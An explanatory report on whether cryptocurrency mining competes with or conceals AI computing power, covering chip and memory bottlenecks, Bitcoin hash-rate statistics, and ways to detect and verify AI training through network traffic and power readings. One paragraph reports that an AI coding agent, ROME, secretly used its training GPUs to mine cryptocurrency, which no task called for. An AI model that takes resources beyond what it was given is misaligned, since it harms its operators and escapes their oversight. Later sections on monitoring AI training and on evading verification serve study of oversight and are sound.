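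AI companies also have little need for miners to free up wafers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), chip designers can get more wafers by outbidding other customers, but more memory or packaging has to wait for new capacity. If orders for mining ASICs ended, wafers might become slightly cheaper, but this would have little effect on the price of an AI chip, because memory made up about two-thirds of its component cost by the end of 2025.

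### Is memory or electricity the limit?

Packaging was the scarcest input in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then roughly doubled its capacity for the main type of packaging, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. Memory became the scarcest input during 2025, partly because new chips carry so much of it. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. By May 2026, all three memory makers had practically sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

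Heffernan (2026), in *The State of the AI Market in Wartime*, thinks the main limit has moved from memory and packaging to electricity, transformers and grid connections. His article is a market commentary that recommends investments, so it is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's component estimates, but it is more recent.

If electricity were the main limit on the whole industry, finished chips would probably pile up in warehouses, and sales would slow as buyers ran out of places to put them. There is little sign of this so far. Chip sales were still growing about 2.5-fold a year in the autumn of 2026. At CoreWeave, the time from a chip's delivery to its first revenue fell from about three months in May 2025 to a few weeks by late that year. But CoreWeave is one well-prepared company, and its experience doesn't show what is happening across the industry. A shortage of power could also lead to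 higher rents for sites, which AI companies are clearly willing to pay, rather than to unused chips.

Memory most likely limits how many AI chips the world makes, while electricity affects where they go and how soon they start running. If so, former mining sites are valuable to the companies that get them but add little to the world total, because most of the chips at Denton would otherwise have gone to another site. The sites would add more if power became the tighter limit, up to the 5% or so of the total that the committed sites could hold.

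Epoch AI expects advanced wafer capacity to become a more serious bottleneck in the next few years. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to a 3-nanometre process and had only just begun shipping in the autumn of 2026. If wafers run short, miners' orders for chips made on the same process will matter more.

### Does mining hide a hardware overhang?

The case for an overhang was much stronger in 2022 than it is now. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia sold about 148,000 A100s, then its leading AI chip, in February and March of that year, equivalent to 47,000 H100s. At that pace, Nvidia would have needed one and a half to three years to sell as much computing power as Ethereum's miners owned. Someone who looked only at the arithmetic could reasonably have worried that AI developers were about to get a large, sudden increase in hardware.

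When the Merge ended mining on Ethereum, AI companies mostly bought new chips rather than used mining cards. Forecasters are unlikely to get a much more direct test of how much mining could add to the supply of AI hardware. Mining cards still tend to have the small memories and poor connections to each other that made the old ones unattractive.

The stock of AI chips has grown so much that a mining fleet the size of Ethereum's would now add little to it, even if the fleet were perfectly usable. At the top estimate of 1.2 million H100-equivalents, the fleet would equal 3% of the stock, or two weeks of sales.

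A lab that wanted far more computing power quickly would do better to rent AI chips that other companies already run. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI (now part of SpaceX) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 16 million were running worldwide, others had nearly 10 million, in data centres with the right memory and networks. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, at least twice the estimate for all GPU mining.

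Neither those chips nor most mining cards are idle, so a buyer has to outbid their current use. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A mining card that was good for AI work would therefore probably be doing some already, unless its owner didn't know how to find customers or mining a coin such as Pearl paid better.

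### Does mining take GPUs from AI?

Mining can make GPUs more expensive for some AI users, as it did when Pearl raised rental prices. The increase probably mostly affected students, hobbyists and small companies that rent budget cards.

Pearl probably had a tiny effect on leading AI developers. Its network was worth about 0.1% of the AI chip stock. GPU rental prices across the industry rose by about 30% in 2026, but Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is the rapid growth of OpenAI and Anthropic.

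Ethereum's boom was much bigger and contributed to a shortage of gaming cards. But the cards that miners bought in 2021 mostly didn't compete with Nvidia's AI chips for production lines. Samsung made the chips for Nvidia's RTX 30 gaming series, while TSMC made the main A100 processor. The gaming cards also didn't use high-bandwidth memory. TSMC did make chips for some AMD cards, so there was some competition for wafers, and researchers who relied on gaming cards had to pay more or wait. This is unlikely to have delayed the largest training runs by more than a few weeks.

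Bitcoin mining competes with AI for wafers and power. The wafers could supply about two months of AI chip production if AI companies got all of them and nothing else were scarce. If memory is the limit, the delay to AI is close to zero. Power is the better argument that Bitcoin has delayed AI, since a megawatt that runs ASICs can't run AI chips at the same time. But miners also built grid connections that AI companies now want and might otherwise have waited years for. Whether Bitcoin has delayed AI on balance depends on whether somebody else would have built those connections earlier, and there's no good evidence on that.

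Spending on Bitcoin machines is too small to draw much investment away from AI. At IREN's prices, replacing every machine once every four years would cost about $4.5 billion a year, while AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Moving all of that money to AI would raise AI spending by less than half a per cent.

### Did mining pay for better AI chips?

Mining may have helped AI hardware indirectly. Miners bought many GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, which could spend some of the revenue on designing better chips. Ethereum's miners spent an estimated $15 billion on processors, which wasn't a trivial amount at the time.

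Chip designers received only part of the $15 billion, because shops and resellers kept a share and often charged inflated prices. Some of the sales also reduced later ones, because gamers could buy miners' used cards instead of new ones. And chip designers spend most of their revenue on things other than research. If all $15 billion had been extra revenue for them and a fifth of it had gone into research (a generous guess), research spending would have risen by $3 billion, spread over several years.

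The timing doesn't support the argument either. AI chip sales grew fastest in 2023, the first full year without Ethereum mining. The capacity sold per quarter rose about sixfold that year, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled. By then, AI customers were paying for their own chips. Mining money could have mattered only earlier, by helping to fund designs or software later used in the AI boom. Any head start it provided seems more likely to have been weeks than years, but measuring it would require knowing which projects Nvidia would have cut without that money, and nobody outside the company seems to know.

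Bitcoin miners paid for wafers rather than GPUs, which helped TSMC cover the cost of new factories. But if miners take only about 2% of advanced wafers, they are minor customers compared with phone makers, who would have wanted those factories anyway.

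## What does a fall in Bitcoin's hash rate say about compute moving to AI?

A fall in Bitcoin's hash rate is weak evidence on its own that compute is moving to AI. The hash rate fell by about a fifth between October 2025 and June 2026, while miners were signing large AI contracts. AI probably caused some of the fall, perhaps a quarter, and the low price of bitcoin probably caused more. Some commentators attributed the fall to the AI contracts, but about three-quarters of the lost hash rate had returned by late October 2026, even though miners were still converting sites to AI.

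### How observers estimate the hash rate

The difficulty and the pace at which blocks arrive are enough to calculate the hash rate. TheEnergyMag (2025) gives the formula:

hash rate = difficulty × 2^32 ÷ average time between blocks in seconds

The difficulty was 134.82 trillion from 14 to 27 November 2026. If blocks had arrived exactly every 600 seconds, the hash rate would have been

134.82 × 10^12 × 4.295 × 10^9 ÷ 600 ≈ 9.65 × 10^20 attempts per second, or 965 EH/s.

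BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that the difficulty then rose by 7.61%, which means that blocks had arrived every 558 seconds on average over the previous two weeks, faster than the ten-minute target. The hash rate over that period was therefore about 1,039 EH/s.

Within a difficulty period of 2,016 blocks, every change in the estimated hash rate comes from the timing of blocks, which depends partly on luck. *An Economic Analysis of Difficulty Adjustment* (2020) models the number of blocks found in a given time as a Poisson process, the usual model for independent random events. If the average number is N, the actual number typically differs from it by about √N, a relative error of 1/√N. A day has about 144 blocks, give or take 12, so an estimate based on one day has an error of about 8%.

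Comparing two estimates adds their errors together (as squares), so a change is about 1.4 times as uncertain as a single figure.

| Period | Blocks | Standard error of the hash rate | Standard error of a change between two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 144 | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Seven days | 1,008 | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| One difficulty period | 2,016 | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 30 days | 4,320 | 1.5% | 2.2% |

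If the hash rate falls by 10%, the expected number of blocks per day drops from 144 to about 130. But even when the hash rate hasn't changed, 130 or fewer blocks are found on about one day in eight, so a single day's block count can't show that it has fallen. Between two difficulty periods, a 10% fall is about three standard errors, and luck alone would produce a fall that large less than once in a thousand comparisons.

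Hash rate estimates averaged over very few blocks can be wildly wrong. In *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?*, Lopp estimated the hash rate at one moment in several ways. The last 1,000 blocks gave 342 EH/s, but the last block alone gave 4,470 EH/s because it came unusually soon after the previous one. The last 10,000 blocks gave 322 EH/s, which was too low because they included weeks when the network was smaller.

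Bitcoin's standard software also slightly overestimates the hash rate. According to *Correcting the error in getnetworkhashrateps* (2025), its estimate from N blocks is too high by a factor of N/(N − 1), which is an error of about 0.7% for a day's blocks and 0.05% for a difficulty period.

Mining pools can measure hash rate more directly, because their members submit solutions to an easier version of the mining problem, which show how much computing they are doing. Lopp added up the pools' published figures and got 362 EH/s, close to his estimate from blocks. But outsiders can't check these figures, so a pool could misreport them.

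### China's ban in 2021

A fall in hash rate that is too large to be explained by chance must have some other cause, which still has to be identified. The clearest case is the fall in mid-2021, which was widely known to be caused by China's crackdown on mining.

Forkast's *Bitcoin hashrate falls to lowest in 22 months amid China mining clampdown* reported a 66% fall, from 171.4 EH/s in mid-May to 58.8 EH/s on the worst Sunday. The estimate rose to 86.2 EH/s soon afterwards. Miners are unlikely to have restarted that many machines so quickly, so random variation in the estimate probably exaggerated the low. Harper and Farahani's *Bitcoin Difficulty Is Down Year Over Year for the Second Time* (2026) puts the loss at roughly half the network, while Smid's *The 2026 Hashrate Contraction* (2026) puts it at nearly 40% within weeks.

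The hash rate fell faster than the difficulty could adjust. Cook (2026) found that the ratio of hash rate to difficulty, which is normally constant apart from noise, dipped noticeably in mid-2021. A slow decline would hardly affect this ratio, because the difficulty would have time to adjust.

Most of the machines still worked, so their owners could move them. Cambridge Judge Business School gives the hash rate of the United States and its share of the total, from which one can work out the size of the whole network:

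| Month | United States | Share of network | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 15.7 EH/s | 10.55% | 149 EH/s |
| June 2021 | 26.2 EH/s | 21.81% | 120 EH/s |
| August 2021 | 42.7 EH/s | 35.40% | 121 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 71.0 EH/s | 37.84% | 188 EH/s |

The American hash rate nearly tripled between June and January, as miners installed both new machines and ones from China. Mining difficulty took 253 days to return to its old record, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026).

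### Weather

Weather can also cause a large fall, but miners switch their machines back on sooner. In June 2025, the hash rate dropped so sharply that forecasts of the next difficulty adjustment reached nearly −10%. TheEnergyMag compared individual pools and found that the steepest drop was at Foundry USA. Foundry's hash rate had fallen several times and recovered, as one would expect if American miners were switching off when summer demand for electricity peaked. Many people blamed disruption in Iran, but Foundry is subject to American sanctions rules and so is unlikely to have many Iranian members. Within days, the forecast had shrunk to just under −8%.

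Winter has a similar effect. In *Why is Bitcoin Mining Hashrate Falling?*, Harper, Thomson and colleagues (2025) describe a cold snap that December during which several American grid operators came close to their highest demand of the year. In Texas, electricity increasingly often cost more than a miner could earn with it. Harper and colleagues count this as one of three causes of that month's fall in hash rate, along with bitcoin's price and inspections of mining sites in Xinjiang, but don't say how much each contributed. They don't mention AI as a cause.

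### The fall of 2025–26

Each new difficulty reflects the hash rate over the previous 2,016 blocks, so past difficulties are a good record of the hash rate. The hash rates below come from the formula and have a standard error of about 2%.

| Difficulty set | Difficulty | Hash rate in the preceding period |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 (record) | 155.97 trillion | 1,116 EH/s |
| Mid-June 2026 | 124.93 trillion | 894 EH/s |
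| 29 October 2026 | 148.36 trillion | 1,062 EH/s |
| 14 November 2026 | 134.82 trillion | 965 EH/s |
| 27 November 2026 | 145.09 trillion | 1,039 EH/s |

Other sources give different sizes for the fall because they average over different periods. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, gives 30-day averages of 1,066 EH/s around the turn of the year, 1,004 EH/s in the spring and 940 EH/s in June. Wu finds that the average for the first quarter of 2026 was about 8% below that of the previous quarter. Harper and colleagues give a seven-day peak of 1,160 EH/s in early October 2025. The June figure of 940 EH/s is 19% below that peak, 16% below the late-October figure in the table and 12% below Philpot's turn-of-the-year average. The highest of many short averages is likely to include a week when miners found blocks unusually fast by chance, so 19% is probably an overestimate.

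The hash rate was still about 941 EH/s at the end of the third quarter, according to Hashrate Index data reported by the newsletter inbitcoinwetrust (2026), but it then recovered quickly. Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026) reported in October that the seven-day average had passed 1,000 EH/s, its highest level since early March.

The fall in Bitcoin's hash rate was not a reliable measure of compute moving to AI. The hash rate rose again in October, with no sign that compute was moving back to mining.

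### Price, electricity and old machines

Bitcoin fell from about $126,000 in October 2025 to the low $60,000s by the middle of 2026. This hit owners of old machines hardest, as a calculation with figures from Harper and colleagues shows. An Antminer S19j Pro, a common older model, uses 29.5 joules per terahash. One petahash per second (PH/s) of these machines draws 29.5 kW, or 708 kWh a day, which costs

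708 kWh × $0.05 ≈ $35 a day.

In December 2025, the older fleet earned about $37 a day, which left its owner less than $2 for wages, repairs and other costs after paying for electricity. In June 2026, income fell to $27.67 a day, within a cent of February's record low, and the owner lost nearly $8 a day by leaving the machines on. A newer fleet at 15 joules per terahash used only $18 of electricity a day, so it could keep running.

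Bitcoin's price, electricity costs and the age of machines are therefore hard to treat as separate causes. An old machine may be profitable at 3 cents per kWh and lose money at 5 cents, but a rise in bitcoin's price can make it profitable at both. Philpot estimated in the spring edition that 252 EH/s of marginal capacity was offline, which is more than the whole fall in hash rate from October to June. If that estimate is roughly right, new machines must have offset some of the lost capacity.

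The timing supports the view that price was the main cause. Mining difficulty reached its lowest point in June, when miners' income was almost back at February's record low. By 1 October, income had recovered to $40.24 per PH/s, according to *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026), a German market report, and the hash rate rose by about 13% that month. In November, bitcoin lost another quarter of its value and the difficulty fell by 9.13%.

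The recovery in late November is harder to explain, because the price was still low. Some owners may have switched off their machines only briefly. Chance may also have contributed, since a difficulty period in which blocks happen to be found slowly looks like a fall in hash rate followed by a recovery. The 9.13% fall was about three standard errors, so it's unlikely to have been chance alone, but the real fall could easily have been 5% or 6%.

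### How much was due to AI?

Wu estimates that the 2,700 MW that 11 listed miners had committed to AI by the end of 2025 could have supported 10–16% of the Bitcoin network, depending on how efficient their mining machines would have been. At 16 joules per terahash, that power would run about 169 EH/s, or 16% of a network of 1,050 EH/s. At 26 joules per terahash, it would run about 104 EH/s, or 10%.

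The 10–16% is an estimate of the hash rate the power could have supported, not of hash rate that disappeared, so its closeness to Philpot's 12% fall doesn't show that AI explains all of the fall. Some of the sites may never have mined at full power, and others were probably still mining. The miners had also made these commitments by the end of 2025, when the hash rate was still close to its record.

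The difference between publicly listed miners and everyone else is better evidence. Listed miners' combined hash rate fell from 368.3 EH/s in the last quarter of 2025 to 319.0 EH/s in the second quarter of 2026, according to TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* (2026). According to a later count in TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026), they lost 56 EH/s, or 15%, over the first half of 2026, while the network lost 10%.

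If the network began the year at 1,070 EH/s, as Smid reports, it lost about 107 EH/s. The listed companies lost 56 EH/s of that, so the other miners lost about 51 of their 700 EH/s, or 7%. Had the listed companies also lost 7%, they would have lost only 27 EH/s. Their extra loss of 29 EH/s is about a quarter of the network's fall, and AI is the obvious explanation for it.

This estimate is crude and could be too low or too high. Listed companies tend to have newer machines, so the low price should have hurt them less than other miners, and AI may account for more of their lost hash rate than estimated. The comparison also omits sites converted by private companies. But listed companies may have sold some of their machines to miners who still run them, in which case the network lost less than 29 EH/s to AI.

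The estimates by country show a similar pattern. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the United States at about 389 EH/s in October 2025, or 37.8% of the global total. A year later the US figure was 335 EH/s, down 14%, while the rest of the world was down about 5%. Most of the AI deals are in the United States, so this is what one would expect if AI were pushing miners out. But American miners also have reasons to switch off that are unrelated to AI, including expensive power and payments for reducing electricity demand. The country figures are also partly guesswork, because nobody can directly observe where a machine is.

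Industry observers disagree about how much AI contributed to the fall. Smid argued in May that AI mattered more than the weak market, because miners were redirecting their capacity on purpose. Philpot thinks mining income was the main cause and AI a longer-term influence. Neither is neutral, since Smid advises mining companies and Philpot works for a company that sells them services. The October recovery supports Philpot's view, because capacity that had moved to AI permanently wouldn't have returned when mining income rose. The network lost about 222 EH/s between the record difficulty and the June low, and it had regained 168 EH/s by late October.

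The recovery doesn't prove that AI had little effect, though, because new machines may have replaced those that AI pushed out.

### How conversions can go unnoticed

A more efficient machine produces the same hash rate with less power. In March 2026, the mining company American Bitcoin announced the purchase of 11,298 machines with a combined 3.05 EH/s at about 13.5 joules per terahash. They need about 41 MW, while older Antminer S19j Pros would need 90 MW for the same hash rate. If the new machines replaced S19j Pros with the same combined hash rate, 49 MW could go to an AI data centre without any change in Bitcoin's hash rate.

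Old sites can also close without their machines leaving the network. Exame describes a company, Sazmining, that sells used Antminer S21 XPs and offers to house them in Paraguay or Texas. The power at the original site can then go to AI while the ASICs keep mining. It isn't clear how many of the machines for sale came from publicly listed miners, or how many are running again.

Most conversions are too small to detect in the hash rate. A 262 MW site with machines that use 20 joules per terahash supplies about 13 EH/s, or 1.3% of the network. That is less than half a standard error when comparing two difficulty periods. Even IREN's removal of 36.5 EH/s in one quarter was little more than one standard error. Quarterly averages are precise enough to show a change of that size, but the price, the weather and the mix of machines also change over three months.

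So a given fall in hash rate is compatible with a very wide range of AI capacity. Suppose the network permanently loses 100 EH/s. At 15 to 29.5 joules per terahash, those machines used 1.5 to 3 GW, enough to run roughly 1 to 3 million H100-equivalents if all of it went to AI chips. If the owners only switched off old machines, the number would be zero. It could also be above 3 million if new mining machines had offset part of the loss.

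Asking miners directly gives better information. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2025) surveyed 49 mining firms that together had nearly 48% of Bitcoin's hash rate. Researchers could regularly ask such firms how much power they had moved away from mining and how much of it AI chips were already using, though this would still miss about half of the network.

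## What can network traffic reveal about a large AI system?

Network traffic from a site that has stopped mining may help show whether it now runs AI, which hash rate can't show because it describes only mining. Even when the traffic is encrypted, an observer can often tell roughly what kind of work the computers are doing, but this depends heavily on where the observer is. An internet provider could easily overlook a large training run in a single data centre, while the company that rents out the machines would almost certainly notice it.

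### Who can see what

Most internet traffic uses an encryption standard called TLS, which hides the content of messages but not their size. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, explains that an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. Anyone who carries the traffic can also see when each message passes and the internet addresses at both ends.

A site's internet provider sees only the volume, timing and endpoints of traffic that enters or leaves the site. It also knows where the site is, because it has to run a cable there. If a company sends its traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), as many do, the provider sees the address of the VPN's server instead of the final destination.

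Cloud companies already record how heavily customers use their computers and how much network traffic those customers produce, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They also know how many chips each customer has rented and for how long. If a customer's 5,000 AI chips have exchanged data almost constantly for two months, the company can work out, without reading any files, that the customer is probably training a model.

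An inspector sees whatever the agreement with the site's owner allows. This could be power meter readings, copies of the data that chips send each other, or the operator's own logs.

### The traffic of four workloads

| Workload | Traffic inside the site | Traffic to and from the outside | Other end of the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Very little | Small, regular messages | Usually a mining pool |
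| Training in one data centre | Very heavy, with every update | Little once the data has arrived | Storage and staff |
| Decentralised training | Heavy between neighbouring chips | Gigabytes at a time, minutes apart | The other nodes |
| Serving users | Depends on the size of the model | Many short streams | Thousands or millions of users |

A mining machine logs in to a pool, receives work and sends back solutions to the pool's easier puzzle. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recorded this traffic for seven coins. About 40% of the packets (the units in which networks carry data) were 36 to 80 bytes long. More than half were 105 to 110 bytes long, compared with fewer than 10% of ordinary packets.

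Training in one data centre produces far more traffic, but hardly any of it leaves the building. At the 4.5 characters per token that McDonald and Bar Or use, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take up about 67 terabytes. If the text arrived evenly over 100 days, the data centre would receive 28 gigabytes an hour, which is unremarkable. A developer can also copy the data to the site before training, and then an internet provider would see almost nothing during the run.

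An AI system can serve many users without sending much data. A million answers of 500 tokens each contain about 2.3 gigabytes of text. The actual traffic is many times larger because many services send each token in a separate message. Still, the number of different users is a much clearer sign of such a service than the number of bytes.

### Bytes per hour

Suppose a 10 MW mining site has 2,800 machines that draw 3.6 kW each. Shi and colleagues recorded 288,440 packets in 296 minutes of Bitcoin mining, or about 58,000 an hour. They ran several virtual machines at once, so this may be the traffic of more than one miner. Their Monero recording has only about 2,400 packets an hour. At 100 bytes per packet, the whole site would exchange

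2,800 × 2,400 × 100 bytes ≈ 0.7 gigabytes an hour

at the lower rate, and about 16 gigabytes at the higher one. The recordings come from ordinary computers, which are far slower than ASICs, but a pool can set the difficulty of its puzzle so that fast machines don't report more often than slow ones.

For the decentralised node, take one of the servers that trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that these servers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. With 8-bit numbers, each synchronisation moved at least 10 gigabytes in each direction. Including a few minutes for the exchange itself, there were about 1.4 synchronisations an hour, so

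1.4 × 2 × 10 gigabytes ≈ 28 gigabytes an hour.

One server with eight H100s therefore exchanges more data than the entire mining site. The server draws only about 11 kW, so it exchanges about 2.5 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, compared with at most 1.6 megabytes for the mining site. An observer who knows both a site's power draw and its traffic could hardly confuse the two.

The balance between uploads and downloads depends on the training method. With Covenant-72B's compressed updates, each participant uploaded about 6 gigabytes an hour and, with 20 participants, had to download over 100 gigabytes an hour. INTELLECT-1's uploads and downloads were much more even.

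If a miner converts its halls to train a model at that site alone, the volume of outside traffic may barely change. A data centre that trains a model by itself might exchange 28 gigabytes an hour or far less, much like the mining site in the example. A better clue for the internet provider would be that messages to the mining pool had stopped.

### Finding miners in encrypted traffic

Researchers have studied mining traffic because companies and universities want to detect unauthorised mining on their computers. In *Cryptomining Makes Noise*, Caprolu, Raponi and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to recognise mining traffic and kept false alarms below 1.5%. It worked best on traffic that didn't pass through a VPN.

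Shi and colleagues combined their mining recordings with about 800,000 packets of ordinary traffic. Their program used the times and lengths of packets, and the addresses and ports at each end. On this data, it detected 99% of the mining traffic, and a second classifier identified the correct coin 99.39% of the time.

It did less well on six hours of traffic from a campus network, which contained 28,074 encrypted streams, 150 of them from mining. The more sensitive version of the program found 132 of the mining streams (88%). It also raised false alarms on about 1,075 ordinary streams (3.85%), so only about one alarm in nine was correct.

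Shi and colleagues filter out false alarms by contacting the suspected server and starting a login in the protocol that miners use. They keep the alarm only if the server responds as a mining pool would. This check removed all the false alarms in the campus test. In a separate test, 147 of 149 known pool addresses responded, but the check would miss servers that respond only to registered users.

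The campus result is good evidence that ordinary miners are easy to find when an observer can check each suspected miner. It doesn't show how much hardware is mining, since one stream may come from a single laptop or from a server that relays messages for a whole site. Shi and colleagues also expect lower accuracy on busier networks and on traffic that doesn't look like ordinary mining.

Traffic can also lead to a discovery nobody was looking for. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic resembling cryptocurrency mining from servers where developers were training ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code. The developers compared the alerts with their own logs and found that ROME had used some of its training GPUs for mining, although none of its tasks called for it.

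### What chatbot traffic gives away

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether someone watching encrypted chatbot traffic can tell what a user is asking about. For each of 28 language models from major providers, they recorded the answers to 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each asked 100 times, and to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages.

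The best classifier scored above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, on a measure that penalizes both missed conversations and false alarms. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, possibly because some services send several tokens together.

McDonald and Bar Or's most alarming projection is that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5–20% of the conversations on a topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 is about that topic. The test included 11,716 unrelated questions, which is too few to establish this. Even a classifier that raised no false alarms on those questions could have a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 4,000. At that rate, there would be two or three false alarms for every conversation on the topic, and the classifier would find at most a fifth of the conversations on the topic. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise caution about the projection.

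The privacy risk remains, since an observer could watch the same person over many conversations. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding text of random length to their messages, which made the attack less accurate but didn't stop it. The attack is of little use for learning about the AI system itself. It reveals something about what users ask, and the server's address already shows which company they are talking to.

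### Power swings in training

Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of whether encrypted traffic can distinguish training from other work on real AI clusters. The closest evidence is about power use. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together, often about once a second. Mining chips never have to wait for each other, so a mining site's load should be much steadier.

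Three studies from 2026 test how well this works, each using measurements taken at a different distance from the chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the readings that GPUs report about themselves, such as power and memory use. They classified 93 workloads that trained a model, 40 that used a finished model to answer requests, and 19 that involved no machine learning, with an average accuracy of 98.2%. However, the operator's software supplies these readings, so an inspector has to trust the operator.

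In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. The most recognisable part of training was the weight update, which depends mainly on memory speed and uses less power than the steps before it. Attaching the probe requires physical access to the machine, though, and they tested only one chip and models of at most 21 billion parameters.

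A meter for a whole building would be much more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for a rhythm of roughly one cycle per second in the building's total power. The rhythm drifts because one slow or overheated chip delays all the others, so the paper uses a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. The method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

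A day has 288 such five-minute periods, so a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms a day at a site that isn't training anything. For this reason, Kimpson and colleagues also combine a full day of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. All of their data is simulated, and their main training run gets 90% of the computers' peak power. Other machinery or software with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

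Real sites may be harder to interpret than the simulation. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes several load patterns, including regular dips, short bursts and long square waves, and notes a lack of real-world data. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) confirms that one large training job can make an entire data centre's power use swing, but engineers there removed the swings with software that keeps waiting chips busy.

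Power draw can fall from its peak to idle within milliseconds, and *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can damage transformers and generators. The team built a device with its own energy storage that smooths a rack's load. If equipment like this becomes common, a steady load will be little help in telling whether a site is training a model.

### Power draw and satellite images

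Total power draw is better evidence of a site's size than of its purpose. The 262 MW at Denton could run roughly 150,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents, depending on how efficient the chips and cooling are, or about 13 EH/s of Bitcoin mining machines. An electricity supplier couldn't tell which from total power draw alone.

Energy use also gives only a rough estimate of computing power, even at a known AI site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that the estimate is difficult if a data centre mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones. Given the range for Denton, someone relying on a meter alone could miss an extra 20,000 H100-equivalents.

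Satellite images can reveal an undeclared site. They show buildings, substations, cooling equipment and construction progress, but not the chips inside or whether those chips are running. A building can have power long before it is full, which may be why Epoch AI's estimate for Denton at the end of 2025 was too high. Satellite images therefore work best in combination with power readings, which show how much of a site is in use.

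At a mining site, an inspector could also use the pool's records of the site's solutions to check whether its mining output matches its power use. A 100 MW site with machines that need 15 joules per terahash should produce about 6.7 EH/s. If the pool sees only 2 EH/s, the owner has to explain where the rest of the power goes. Old machines could account for part of the gap, since at 29.5 joules per terahash the same power gives 3.4 EH/s. No similar check exists for AI, because training doesn't produce a steady stream of results that outsiders can verify as easily.

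### Proposals to verify limits on AI training

Countries that agreed to limit AI training would want to know whether the others were complying. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Scher and Thiergart list twelve ways to check, including inspections and comparing a data centre's energy use with what its owner reports. Some, such as intelligence gathering, don't need the consent of the country under suspicion. They also suggest jointly monitored entrances and cameras, so that nobody can move chips in or out unnoticed. They think countries could have the monitored entrances ready in under two years.

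The most detailed of these proposals is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed. It covers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. Inspectors must check both that the declared work is what the owner says it is and that there is no undeclared work at known or hidden data centres.

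Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

With sensors, inspectors can audit the work that a cluster's owner declares. Suppose the power readings suggest that the cluster did 1,000 chip-months of work, but the declared jobs add up to only 700. Inspectors can repeat parts of those jobs on a computer they trust to confirm that the jobs needed 700 chip-months. The owner would then need to explain the remaining 300. The result depends on the accuracy of the estimated total, and mixed chips and uncertain efficiency make that total harder to estimate.

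Copying the data sent between chips would reveal far more than an internet provider can see. The main objection is that this data could expose a company's models, code or customers. Baker and colleagues want the data to stay confidential during analysis, and they want both sides to vet the devices. They also worry that monitoring could concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

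Cost is another obstacle. Inspectors would need their own secure computers and new sensors in every large data centre, and owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical methods until these improve substantially, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon. Baker and Kulp each also worked on one of the power studies above, so tests by people who didn't help propose the idea would be useful.

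A rule that covers only systems with thousands of chips wouldn't apply to Covenant-72B, which probably used a few hundred at most, or to any of the other decentralised runs with detailed reports. That may be acceptable because those runs are far behind the largest ones.

Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about developers who split a large run between several cloud companies, each of which would see only a small customer. They suggest looking at how much data each group of machines exchanges and with which addresses. This requires the cloud companies to share information, and the signal gets weaker as nodes synchronise less often. They distinguish these runs, which one developer controls, from runs that volunteers carry out without central control, which would be harder to regulate or stop because no single company would be responsible.

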